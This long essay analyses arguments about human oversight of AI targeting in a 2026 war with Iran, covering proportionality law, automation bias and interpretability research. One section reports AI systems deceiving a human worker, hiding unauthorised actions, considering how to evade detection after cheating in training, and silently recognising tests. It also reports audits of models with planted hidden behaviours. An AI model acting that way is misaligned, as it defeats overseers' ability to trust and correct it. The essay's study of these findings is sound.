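Humanitarian and religious leaders had taken positions on military AI well before this war, and their best-known statements are not about Iran. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has paid more attention than most to decision support, has argued since 2019 that software that advises on the use of force should support human judgement and must not replace it. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly asked governments to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

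Pope Leo XIV came closest to the later argument about Iran. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, two months before the war, Leo wrote that AI had worsened the tragedy of armed conflict. He argued that leaders were increasingly avoiding responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. This criticises the people in command more than the software, and it applies to an officer who approves recommendations without reading them as well as to an autonomous weapon.

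After the Minab strike, the UN human rights office called for a prompt and impartial investigation. The demand applied whether or not AI had been involved, since the families were owed an explanation.

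## Anna Hehir's argument of 3 April that AI warfare is outpacing control

Anna Hehir is head of military AI governance at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long campaigned for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Five weeks into the war, Tech Policy Press published her case against current practice, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). It is a short opinion article, and she does not set it out as a formal argument, but the reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

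1. The faster the software works, the harder it is for people to notice and correct its errors.
2. The people who are supposed to catch those errors tend to trust the software, which also gives them more material than they can check.
3. AI lets a military strike so many targets that civilian deaths can reach a total that the law, which judges strikes one at a time, never addresses.
4. Governments therefore need binding national and international rules that require meaningful human control.

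Hehir illustrates the danger of speed with an imagined case. A language model partly invents an intelligence assessment, the assessment feeds into a target recommendation, an officer approves it in seconds, and a swarm of autonomous drones might carry it out. Her real example is the Minab strike, which she uses only as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence, acknowledging that most accounts attribute it to human error. That is fair, although planners had months to prepare that target. Her toll of "nearly 200" is higher than any Iranian count.

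She cites automation bias and the few seconds that operators reportedly spent on targets in Gaza as evidence that reviewers defer to machines. She also says that people who rely too much on software lose the skill to judge for themselves. Later figures give some support to her point about overload. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens a day during the campaign. If the 50,000 people with access to Maven had shared that equally, each would have had about 1,200 pages a day. Nobody reads that much, so software processes the text and staff see summaries. An officer may therefore not feel overloaded while depending on text that no person has checked.

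### Where her facts come from

Most of Hehir's factual claims have a real source, but several of them lost a qualification on the way into her article.

Hehir writes that the United States and Israel "claimed to have hit 4,000 targets" in the first four days, but the total is an estimate from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). The US part of it is an official count of more than 2,000. Israel announced 500 targets on the first day but gave no four-day total, and Airwars assumed that Israel had kept up that rate. WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran* described the total as "jointly claimed" by the two countries, which is close to Hehir's wording.

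The estimate is reasonable. Israel reported 1,600 "strike sorties" by 4 March, according to Long War Journal's *Israel conducts 1,600 strikes on Iran in 4 days of war* (2026), and an aircraft can hit more than one target on a sortie. However, The Jerusalem Post cautions that Israeli and American targets are not entirely comparable in size. Hehir adds that 4,000 is more than the coalition against ISIS hit in its first six months, when it declared just over 3,000. That is probably right, but only if Airwars' estimate for Israel is included, since the American count alone would be well below the coalition's total.

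Her statement that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour is wrong. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) described the Army's goal as 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which included dismissing targets as well as choosing them. A unit that rejected 990 possible targets and struck ten would meet the goal, though 1,000 decisions an hour is still fast enough to worry about. According to AFCEA, a defence communications association, General Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps used "1,000 decisions an hour" as the name for regular checks on inaccuracies in the Maven software. He gave Maven a "C" and said the corps would welcome anything better.

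Hehir also describes a recent navy test in which a "rogue drone" escaped human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The accident happened on 23 June 2025, while a support boat was towing the drone boat out of a Californian harbour. An "inadvertent command" started the drone's engine, according to a navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The drone accelerated past the support boat and turned it over. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The navy did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command, and Reuters later quoted an unnamed insider who blamed both software failures and human error. The three-minute figure appears in neither report. The accident shows that complicated software can fail suddenly, but it is weak evidence about AI in targeting because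 the drone was under tow and was not choosing a target.

The interfaces with points and quotas are harder to identify, because Hehir doesn't say whose they are. Readers of an article about Iran would naturally assume they were American or Israeli. Her description fits ePoints, a Ukrainian scheme that officials in Kyiv call the only one of its kind in the world, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or disable and each piece of equipment they destroy, and can spend the points on more drones. An infantryman was worth 12 points in 2025, and enemy drone pilots are now worth twice as much as infantrymen. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* extends the rewards to snipers and some air-defence crews. The closest thing to a quota is President Zelensky's stated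 aim of about 50,000 Russian losses a month.

Ukraine's scheme of awarding points for kills could well encourage units to shoot too readily, but it is poor evidence for Hehir's claim that militaries want minimal human involvement. Ukraine awards the points after an attack, based on at least two videos, and in the attack the newspaper describes, a remote pilot was watching the soldier through the drone's camera. Hehir also lists Zelensky among the leaders who have called for strong rules on military AI.

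Her figure of 130 governments in favour of a treaty is accurate. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for one, gave the same number in August. In April 2025, *The Political Landscape* (2025) reported 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. *Solutions*, a guide to the treaty campaign, identifies the United States and Israel as opponents, and a treaty generally binds only the states that join it.

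### A thousand lawful strikes

Hehir asks whether the law has fallen behind if a military carries out 1,000 strikes in a day. A military must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike, and a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful. A thousand such strikes would kill 10,000 civilians, although a conscientious lawyer might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

Ten deaths per strike is far above what happened in Iran. Vision of Humanity reports that HRANA, a US-based Iranian human rights group, counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. Even if American strikes had caused all of them, that would be about one death for every eight of the 13,000 targets. At ten per target, the American campaign alone would have killed 130,000 civilians. But the reasoning also holds for a smaller average, because the deaths still add up over many strikes and the proportionality rule sets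 no limit on the total.

The rule also sets no limit for a single strike. A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and gave two easy cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. Most real cases fall between the two, and the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh them the same way.

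Lawyers sometimes count several strikes together. States have insisted that military advantage be judged from "the attack considered as a whole". Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, takes this to mean a set of actions whose military value depends on one another. One of her examples is a group of anti-aircraft sites. Suppose there are ten sites and an attack on each would probably kill four civilians. Destroying one site might gain the attacker almost nothing, because the other nine would still cover the area. Destroying all ten might open a safe route for aircraft. The planners should then weigh the value of that route against all 40 expected deaths. Gillard stresses that they must count the same strikes when assessing advantage and harm, so they can't weigh the advantage of destroying ten sites against the deaths from attacking one.

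The 1,000 strikes Hehir cites would count together only if they depended on one another in this way. A barracks in the north and a drone factory in the south would normally need separate assessments. But a lawyer could argue that much of the opening day's bombing was a single operation, since the strikes on air defences helped the aircraft that attacked everything else. The commander would then have to consider a much larger expected toll but could also claim a much larger advantage, so grouping the strikes wouldn't necessarily protect more civilians.

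The tribunal's judges came closer to Hehir's concern in the *Kupreškić* case in January 2000. They suggested that repeated attacks in the "grey area" between clearly lawful and unlawful might break the law through their cumulative effect. The committee on the NATO bombing quoted this passage but replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because they accumulate. It thought the judges must have meant an overall comparison of the civilian victims with the campaign's goals. Gillard found little, if any, support for adding up separate attacks. In any case, the judges were discussing doubtful attacks, whereas every strike in Hehir's example is lawful.

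The gap she points to is therefore real, but AI did not create it. Lubell and Cohen described it in *Strategic Proportionality* (2020), with reference to Israel's earlier operations in Gaza. Israel held that humanitarian law did not require it to assess total civilian deaths if each operation was proportionate. The separate law on when states may go to war does require force used in self-defence to be proportionate overall, but lawyers often apply this requirement only to the initial decision to fight. Lubell and Cohen argue that the law should require leaders to keep weighing the total harm against their strategic aims throughout a conflict. Since 2023, Georgetown Law's Center on National Security has been working on a policy framework to fill the same gap.

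AI can make the gap matter more by removing a practical limit on strikes, the shortage of targets, as Gospel did for Israel in Gaza. The number of strikes then depends on other things. In Iran, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which Small Wars Journal attributes to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets. Preparing targets therefore still helped limit the pace, even with Maven.

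The proportionality rule also restrains strikes in a way Hehir does not discuss. A military working down a ranked list of targets gains less from each successive strike. Ten expected civilian deaths may be acceptable for the ninth target but excessive for the nine-hundredth, so a commander who applies the rule honestly should reject more proposals as the war goes on. This requires someone to reassess what each target is still worth, a step that a fast-moving staff could easily skip.

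Accumulation may matter even more for mistakes. If a staff judged 99% of 13,000 targets correctly, it would still hit 130 wrong sites. Investigators could treat each case as an isolated accident, although anyone who knew the error rate could have predicted the total. The Minab deaths fit this argument about mistakes better than Hehir's, because proportionality applies to civilians who die in an attack on a military objective, and the Americans had apparently mistaken a school for one.

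### Whether her remedy would cover Maven

Hehir shifts between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. Her evidence about Iran mostly concerns software that recommends targets to officers, but she calls for laws requiring meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, which neither the US nor Israel is known to have used in Iran. Even if the treaty she supports had been in force on 28 February and bound both countries, CENTCOM could have used Maven as it did.

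The treaty under discussion would also not ban all autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit the most unacceptable ones and regulate the rest, but neither tier would cover decision support.

Other critics of the war have made the same leap from decision-support software to autonomous weapons. Jackson and Spitler, in *The Future of AI in Warfare*, begin with the software that helped plan the bombing and then call for international agreements on autonomous weapons, though they also want governments to require auditable AI systems. One reason may be that diplomats have spent years on autonomous weapons. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, say UN expert groups have focused narrowly on outlawing fully autonomous weapons while militaries deploy decision-support tools.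 Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons for this reason.

Hehir's claim that autonomous weapons "cannot distinguish between a combatant and a child" is too absolute and may soon be out of date, because AI models are improving quickly. But she also argues that a weapon able to tell people apart would be dangerous, because governments and terrorists could use it to kill chosen individuals or groups. Better technology would therefore not remove her objection to autonomous weapons, though it might remove some of her objections to decision support, which are mainly about errors and people failing to catch them.

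A defender of Hehir could reply that the label matters less than what the officer does. If an officer approves a recommendation in three seconds without opening the evidence, the software has in effect selected the target. On this view, the treaty should cover more, and most of the measures she proposes would suit Maven too. She wants clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, legal and ethical review before deployment, verified reliability, and strict limits on where, when and how a military may use a system. A limit on pace might have helped at Minab if it had given analysts time to look at a recent picture. Testing Maven alone would not have revealed that the Defense Intelligence Agency's record of the school was years out of date.

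Existing law also gives her more support than she claims. Militaries must do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checks can't use the lack of time as an excuse. This is most convincing for a fixed site like the Minab base. It is weaker for a missile launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy then determines how much time there is.

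Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, extends the duty to software in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). She argues that commanders must verify the target and also assess the reliability of the systems that process their intelligence. Having a person make the final decision is not enough if opaque or poorly tested software has filtered what that person sees. If Gbele is right, much of Hehir's complaint about speed concerns a duty that militaries already have. Outsiders cannot find out whether militaries have met it, because the target folders and software logs are secret.

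*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that misunderstandings about AI in the Iran strikes have obscured a deeper question of how quickly militaries are giving up deliberation for speed. This concern is close to Hehir's main worry and does not depend on autonomous weapons.

### Precision and scale

Hehir writes that companies sell these systems as a means of precise killing, but that they really enable "killing at scale". The systems could make killing both more precise and more frequent. If software halves the average number of civilian deaths per strike and the military doubles its strikes, the same number of civilians die.

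There are good reasons to think software could lower the average. Staff who learn in time that a launcher has moved next to a block of flats can call off the strike or choose a smaller bomb. Probasco describes the older manual process, from collecting data to matching munitions and seeking permission, as full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error. American rules of engagement generally require reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate, and recent images from several sensors make that certainty easier to reach. Speed might also spare civilians if it shortened a war.

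The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) urges caution about such promises. Urban fighting and information operations make it harder to know what is happening in battle, and more data does not help much if the enemy has planted some of it. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns that militaries may use the software's reputation for accuracy, together with the law, to justify destruction. Hehir similarly warns that a military could cause as many deaths as indiscriminate bombing while claiming "data-driven precision".

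Airwars' records of earlier campaigns allow a rough comparison. The table adds the American target count and HRANA's death toll for the 2026 war.

| Campaign | Targets declared | Civilians reported killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, about the first month, 2023 | 11,000 | more than 6,000 | about 55 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | at least 271 | about 17 |
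| United States in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | at least 258 | about 26 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | 900 | more than 200 | about 22 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | more than 13,000 (US only) | more than 1,700 | about 13 |

The 2026 war has the lowest rate in the table but the second-highest number of deaths. A supporter of the software could note that the rate was half that of the American campaign in Yemen a year earlier. Hehir could answer that more than six times as many civilians died in the 2026 war as in the Yemen campaign.

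Neither comparison is very reliable. HRANA's toll includes people killed by Israel, while the target count leaves out Israel's targets, so the true rate may be lower. It could also be higher, because Iran shut down the internet and many deaths may have gone unreported. Rates are also hard to compare between wars because a "target" can be anything from a single missile launcher to a block of flats.

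The rates also don't measure what the software contributed. Israel used AI heavily in Gaza, where the rate was by far the highest, so such tools clearly don't guarantee a low rate. NATO had a low rate without such tools in 1999, when it killed about 500 civilians in 10,484 strike sorties, or one for every 21 sorties. Airwars lists other things that affect the toll, including population density, rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence.

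If Maven saves an analyst an hour on one target folder, the analyst can spend that hour looking for a school next door or preparing another folder. The Pentagon's incentives favoured preparing another folder, since Hegseth's January strategy rewarded speed and usage, and he had cut most of the civilian harm mitigation staff. A military could instead limit its daily strikes to the number that its reviewers can check properly, and use the software to improve those checks. Hehir's argument about scale would have much less force against such a military. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have announced such a limit in Iran.

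## Uri Maoz's argument of 16 April that human oversight of AI in war is an illusion

Anna Hehir worried mainly that people have too little time to check the software's output. Thirteen days later, Uri Maoz argued that more time might not help. Maoz is a neuroscientist at Chapman University in California who studies intentions, or how people settle on an action and commit to it. In research summarised in *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, his team recorded from electrodes inside people's brains and could reliably decode their commitment to act. He also directs a project whose website, *The Neuroscience of Intentions and Agency*, includes the question of what intentions, if any, AI has.

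He brought that question to the war in an article for MIT Technology Review, *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026). Maoz considers the usual debate about how far humans should stay in the loop a comforting distraction, because it assumes that the person in the loop can tell what the system is doing. Modern AI is opaque even to the people who build it. An officer approving a recommendation sees its predicted result but not what the system was aiming at. Maoz uses the term "intention gap" for the distance between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand.

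Maoz's illustration involves a hospital. In a simple case of that kind, a commander might ask planning software for the surest way to disable an arms factory. The software recommends bombing a storage building at the edge of the site and gives a high probability of success. The commander sees a lawful target and a good plan, and approves it. But the explosion will also wreck a hospital next door, and the probability of success is so high partly because the fire brigade will go to the hospital and let the factory burn.

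Maoz wants much more research into the intentions of AI systems, using both the methods of computer scientists who study the inner workings of models and those that neuroscientists developed to study human intentions. He also wants Congress to require tests of a military system's intentions as well as its performance.

The hospital case shows why intentions could matter legally. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention so that someone can intend an outcome without intending every side effect they expect. If the damage to the hospital is a side effect, the commander must weigh it under the proportionality rule. If the plan works partly by damaging the hospital, the commander is arguably attacking the hospital, which proportionality cannot excuse. The forecast of civilian deaths could be the same in both cases.

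But the officer could reject this plan without knowing the software's aims. A map showing the hospital and a separate estimate of the blast would be enough, and American planners are supposed to have both. A hidden aim is most dangerous when reviewers have nothing independent to check the recommendation against. That could happen more often as one platform takes over more steps, and Maven already proposes targets, weapons and plans of attack.

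### How opacity differs from haste and deference

Responsible Statecraft makes the more familiar objection that people cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. A military could meet that objection by hiring more reviewers or bombing less. It could also discourage rubber-stamping, for example by checking how often officers reject a recommendation. These measures would not satisfy Maoz, because an unhurried and suspicious officer could open every link in a target folder and find good evidence for the recommendation, yet that evidence might not be why the software made it.

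The three problems are separate in principle but make each other worse. An officer who can't find out why a target is on the list can do little but trust it, and a short deadline leaves no time to check other sources. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, also warns of an "illusion of human control", but blames the speed of the machines. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, say that oversight is undermined by opacity, incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability, among other things. They conclude that the main failure is not technological.

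Some of the apparent opacity is due to secrecy. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, Brianna Rosen asks whether Israeli officials can fully explain how their targeting software generated its outputs. They may be unable to, or they may be withholding the explanation. Israel's army presumably knows which data Gospel uses, for instance, but has not disclosed it. DiNapoli cites *The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book by the law professor Ashley Deeks on what happens when government secrecy surrounds software that is hard to understand. Research into how models work internally can help people understand the software, but it cannot remove the secrecy.

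### Which parts of the software could have intentions

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention in AI. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook calls the attempt to write one "the road to hell". A common starting point is "choice with commitment". On this account, someone with an intention has settled on an outcome, looks for ways to bring it about, tracks whether they are succeeding, and rules out conflicting plans.

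The image-recognition models in Maven only label what is in a picture. They can have serious hidden flaws, such as their early trouble with snow, but showing them pictures of snow reveals that flaw.

A data-fusion platform doesn't fit Maoz's argument much better. Maven's rankings have an aim only in the sense that someone decided what moves a target up the list. If the formula ignores the age of a record, an officer needs to know that, but Palantir or the Pentagon could tell them. No one would have to study a neural network to find out unless a language model does the ranking.

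The question is harder for language models, which summarise reports and can recommend targets. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and then deceived the worker. The paper treats this as possibly something like an intention, although the goal behind it came from the human who set the task.

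Other philosophers are more doubtful. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot may choose well at each step without being committed to any outcome, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems have the agency people attribute to them. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, takes a middle position. In an AITEC podcast interview, he explained why current models resemble agents with intentions in some respects but not in others.

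The most direct reply to Maoz, *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, calls his use of "intention" a likely category error. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but nobody would study its desires. The comparison is fair for an image classifier but too dismissive of recent language models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Whether or not those models had intentions in the philosophical sense, an officer would want to know if the model summarising intelligence reports might do something similar. No public evidence shows that any targeting software has done so.

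Models can also fail without pursuing any aim. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* examines whether failing systems systematically pursue the wrong goal or are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. A test for hidden intentions would miss the second kind of failure. Maoz's vocabulary will probably suit military software better in a few years, because Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations. An agent that carries out a long task by itself has more opportunity to pursue something its users didn't ask for.

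### What researchers can read inside a model

According to the summary printed with Maoz's article, "we don't really understand AI's inner workings", so "we're effectively flying blind". It is still broadly true that people don't understand AI's inner workings. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. But "flying blind" was already an exaggeration in April, and was a greater one by December.

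Three weeks after the article appeared, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It presents a method for turning a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal state, into readable text. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

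Researchers who applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives another example, in which Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task and the decoded text showed it considering how to avoid detection. This is close to what Maoz was asking for, since someone reading only the models' answers would have missed both.

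However, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they vary with the layer of the network researchers examine, so a finding needs confirmation by another method. The deeper difficulty, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, is that there is no answer key for what a model was computing. If the description mentions dogs while the model is reading a recipe, it is probably wrong, but no one can be sure.

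They also cover only part of a model's processing. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues identified a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that a model can report on and use in silent reasoning (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A much larger share of the processing is automatic and happens outside these patterns. If the reason for a recommendation lies there, this technique may not reveal it.

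Another way to judge progress is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with such behaviours, and many of the models were trained not to confess. Tools that look inside the models sometimes helped, but an automated investigator did best with tools that worked from outside, mainly by having other models write varied prompts. Its success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

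In November, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported that a small amount of extra training can reveal a hidden behaviour even when the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. This would be valuable for testing a military model, since testers can hardly reproduce the first day of a war. But the behaviours were planted in controlled settings, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will work as well on those that arise naturally in training.

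At the start of December 2026, researchers can often tell which ideas are active in a language model, and sometimes catch it concealing something. They can't fully explain why it made a recommendation, or show that it has no hidden aim. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original goal of fully understanding these networks, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey says this is partly because the simplest check, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

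Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the models it studies and has an interest in showing that it can inspect them. The evidence also concerns Claude when Anthropic itself is running it. The company can't directly see how the military uses Claude on classified networks, so someone in government would have to do any such monitoring of a model inside Maven.

### What a legal test of intentions would involve

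If Congress adopted Maoz's proposal now, testers would have methods but no standard for deciding whether a system passes. They could report that they looked for hidden aims in several ways and found none. Such a report would be useful even though the tests could miss hidden aims, just as a medical scan can miss a tumour and still be useful.

The military would have to repeat the tests for each new version of a model. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes a proof by Bakman and colleagues that testing a fixed model from the outside cannot guarantee its behaviour after an update. A model can pass every safety test and then become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training step. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models would leave little time for such testing.

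*Measure what the machine does not what it means* instead proposes hundreds of benchmarks to measure the error rates of every part of a targeting system under realistic conditions, as regulators require for medicines and aircraft autopilots. The military should also measure how often its existing human process harms civilians, and use an AI component only if it does better. This is a good standard, although neither the United States nor Israel has published the figures needed to apply it.

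Benchmarks are clearly the better approach for image classifiers and casualty estimates. They are less reliable for a language model that can detect a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did without stating this in its output, because good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. Maoz's argument is stronger here, since testers need a way to examine the model's internals, if only to find out whether it detected the test. The reply also supports research on models' internals, but objects to describing the results in mental terms.

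### Minab and the limits of the objection

The known fault at Minab was an outdated record that labelled a school as a military building. An officer who could read the software's aims perfectly would presumably have found something like "destroy this building on the naval base", which the officer also wanted. The officer needed to know where the label came from and how old it was.

The reply to Maoz cites Minab against him in this way, but it overstates the evidence when it refers to "the model that helped select that target", since nobody has established that a model did. Its practical suggestion is better. It proposes a program that only flags reference data older than the target's last confirmed status. A simple comparison of dates could do much of this, without a neural network whose intentions would need to be studied.

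Thorne (2026) argues in *The Real Skynet Trap* that machines only have to be wrong and trusted by the people in charge to cause a catastrophe. An incident from the same war fits that description. CNN reported in September that American forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Their belief came from an "entirely false" report that an analyst had produced with AI's help, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

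CNN's report does not explain how the analyst had used AI, so a strange failure inside a model is possible. But *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) reports a more ordinary explanation from Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

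This is also a kind of opacity, and militaries could do much more about it today. A system can show the source and date of every claim in a target folder even if no one understands the model that wrote the summary. Human Rights Watch asks for both traceability and explainability in all military AI systems. At Minab, traceability would have been more useful than explainability, provided that someone had checked the dates.

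None of this refutes Maoz's warning about future systems, because a disaster caused by an outdated record doesn't make one caused by an AI system's hidden aim less likely. But the disaster does suggest that Congress should not delay cheaper fixes while it waits for a science of AI intentions.

### Whether a person in the loop is still worth having

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic had called human oversight of military AI illusory four years before Maoz, but for a different reason. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, a War on the Rocks article, Davidovic (2022) imagines software that identifies legitimate targets more accurately than people can. In testing, staff keep rejecting its correct answers whenever something that looks like a school bus, but isn't one, stands next to the target. When the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the staff begin to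 agree with the software.

Each step is reasonable, and test accuracy rises, but the developers have also adjusted the display until the human says yes. If a real school bus later appears, the officer may not see it. Davidovic argues that oversight can therefore be illusory even when the operator has enough time and the software can provide explanations. If she is right, closing Maoz's intention gap would not be enough to make human control real.

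She also argues that some systems, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles, work better when no one has to approve each action, and that insisting on human approval for them in the name of safety makes little sense. People can still exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the system or choose its settings. This is convincing for missile defence, where a person is too slow, but less convincing for a strike on a fixed building that planners have had months to prepare, where a review adds little delay and can prevent a great deal of harm.

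It is possible to defend human judgement without believing that people are reliable. Ramos (2026), who was in a Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, defends it in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, but there is too little public evidence to show how carefully officers exercised it.

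The best-known example of a useful human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged an apparent American missile launch to be a false alarm and decided not to report it to his superiors. He did not know what had gone wrong inside the warning system, but he knew that a real first strike would probably involve far more missiles than the handful the computer showed.

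Maoz is wrong if he means that nobody can usefully oversee a system without understanding how it works. A person can reject a bad recommendation by checking it against information the software has not already filtered, provided they have enough time and authority to act on what they find. At Minab, a reviewer with a recent satellite picture could have seen the school's play area without knowing how Maven worked.

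## What is known about people checking machine recommendations at speed

An officer can catch a bad recommendation without understanding the software behind it, but critics of the war doubt that officers had a real chance to do so in Iran and describe human approval there as a formality. The public evidence for this view is indirect, mainly the pace of the strikes, the cuts to civilian harm staff and reports that analysts may not have rechecked older targets. The evidence against it includes Admiral Cooper's assurance about human decisions and the months that planners had to prepare many of the targets. Critics also point to Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the early reports of such hasty decisions probably wrong, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*.

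The Pentagon has not published the share of recommendations that American officers rejected, and that figure alone would not show how carefully they checked. Officers who approve 99% of recommendations may be approving them without checking, or the recommendations may be good. Researchers can tell the difference only when they know which recommendations were right, so the best evidence comes from experiments. None of the experiments described here used Maven or involved a real strike.

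### How much time each target could have had

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because people can review different targets at the same time. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran. Assuming twenty reviewers, the size of the Maven cell in the Army's exercises, each working twelve hours, they would have had 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes per target. If every target needed both an analyst and a lawyer from that group, each would have had about seven minutes.

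Even the figure of 14 minutes may be misleading, because staff had prepared many first-day targets long before. An analyst could have spent days on a missile base in 2025 and then only needed to check whether anything had changed. Later in the campaign, when American forces struck roughly 300 targets a day, the same twenty people would have had 48 minutes for each. But more of those targets were probably new, so analysts would have had to do more of the work in that time. Checking could therefore have been more hurried in the slower weeks than on the first day.

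The person who gives final approval has the least time. A single commander who approved 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each. Commanders presumably shared the work or approved targets in batches. Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College, warn that overloaded officers will bundle many machine recommendations into one decision and lose track of what they are approving. If that happened, the military could still truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

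### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

Automation bias, which Hehir lists among the reasons militaries are giving up control, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine. An officer might approve a strike on a "missile store" even though the picture in the folder shows a playground. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, if a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, the software raises no alert and the officer doesn't look.

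Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check. Semafor's account of the usual process suggests that the Minab reviewers may never have compared satellite images because nothing looked odd. If so, that resembles an error of omission, whether or not AI had chosen the target.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Crews trusted the machine too much in 2003, when faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Their established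 practice was to rely on the automated settings. Telling officers to distrust the software would prevent accidents like those of 2003 but risk more like the one in 1988.

People are especially prone to skip independent checks of a machine's recommendations when they already have a lot to think about. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this finding to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military.

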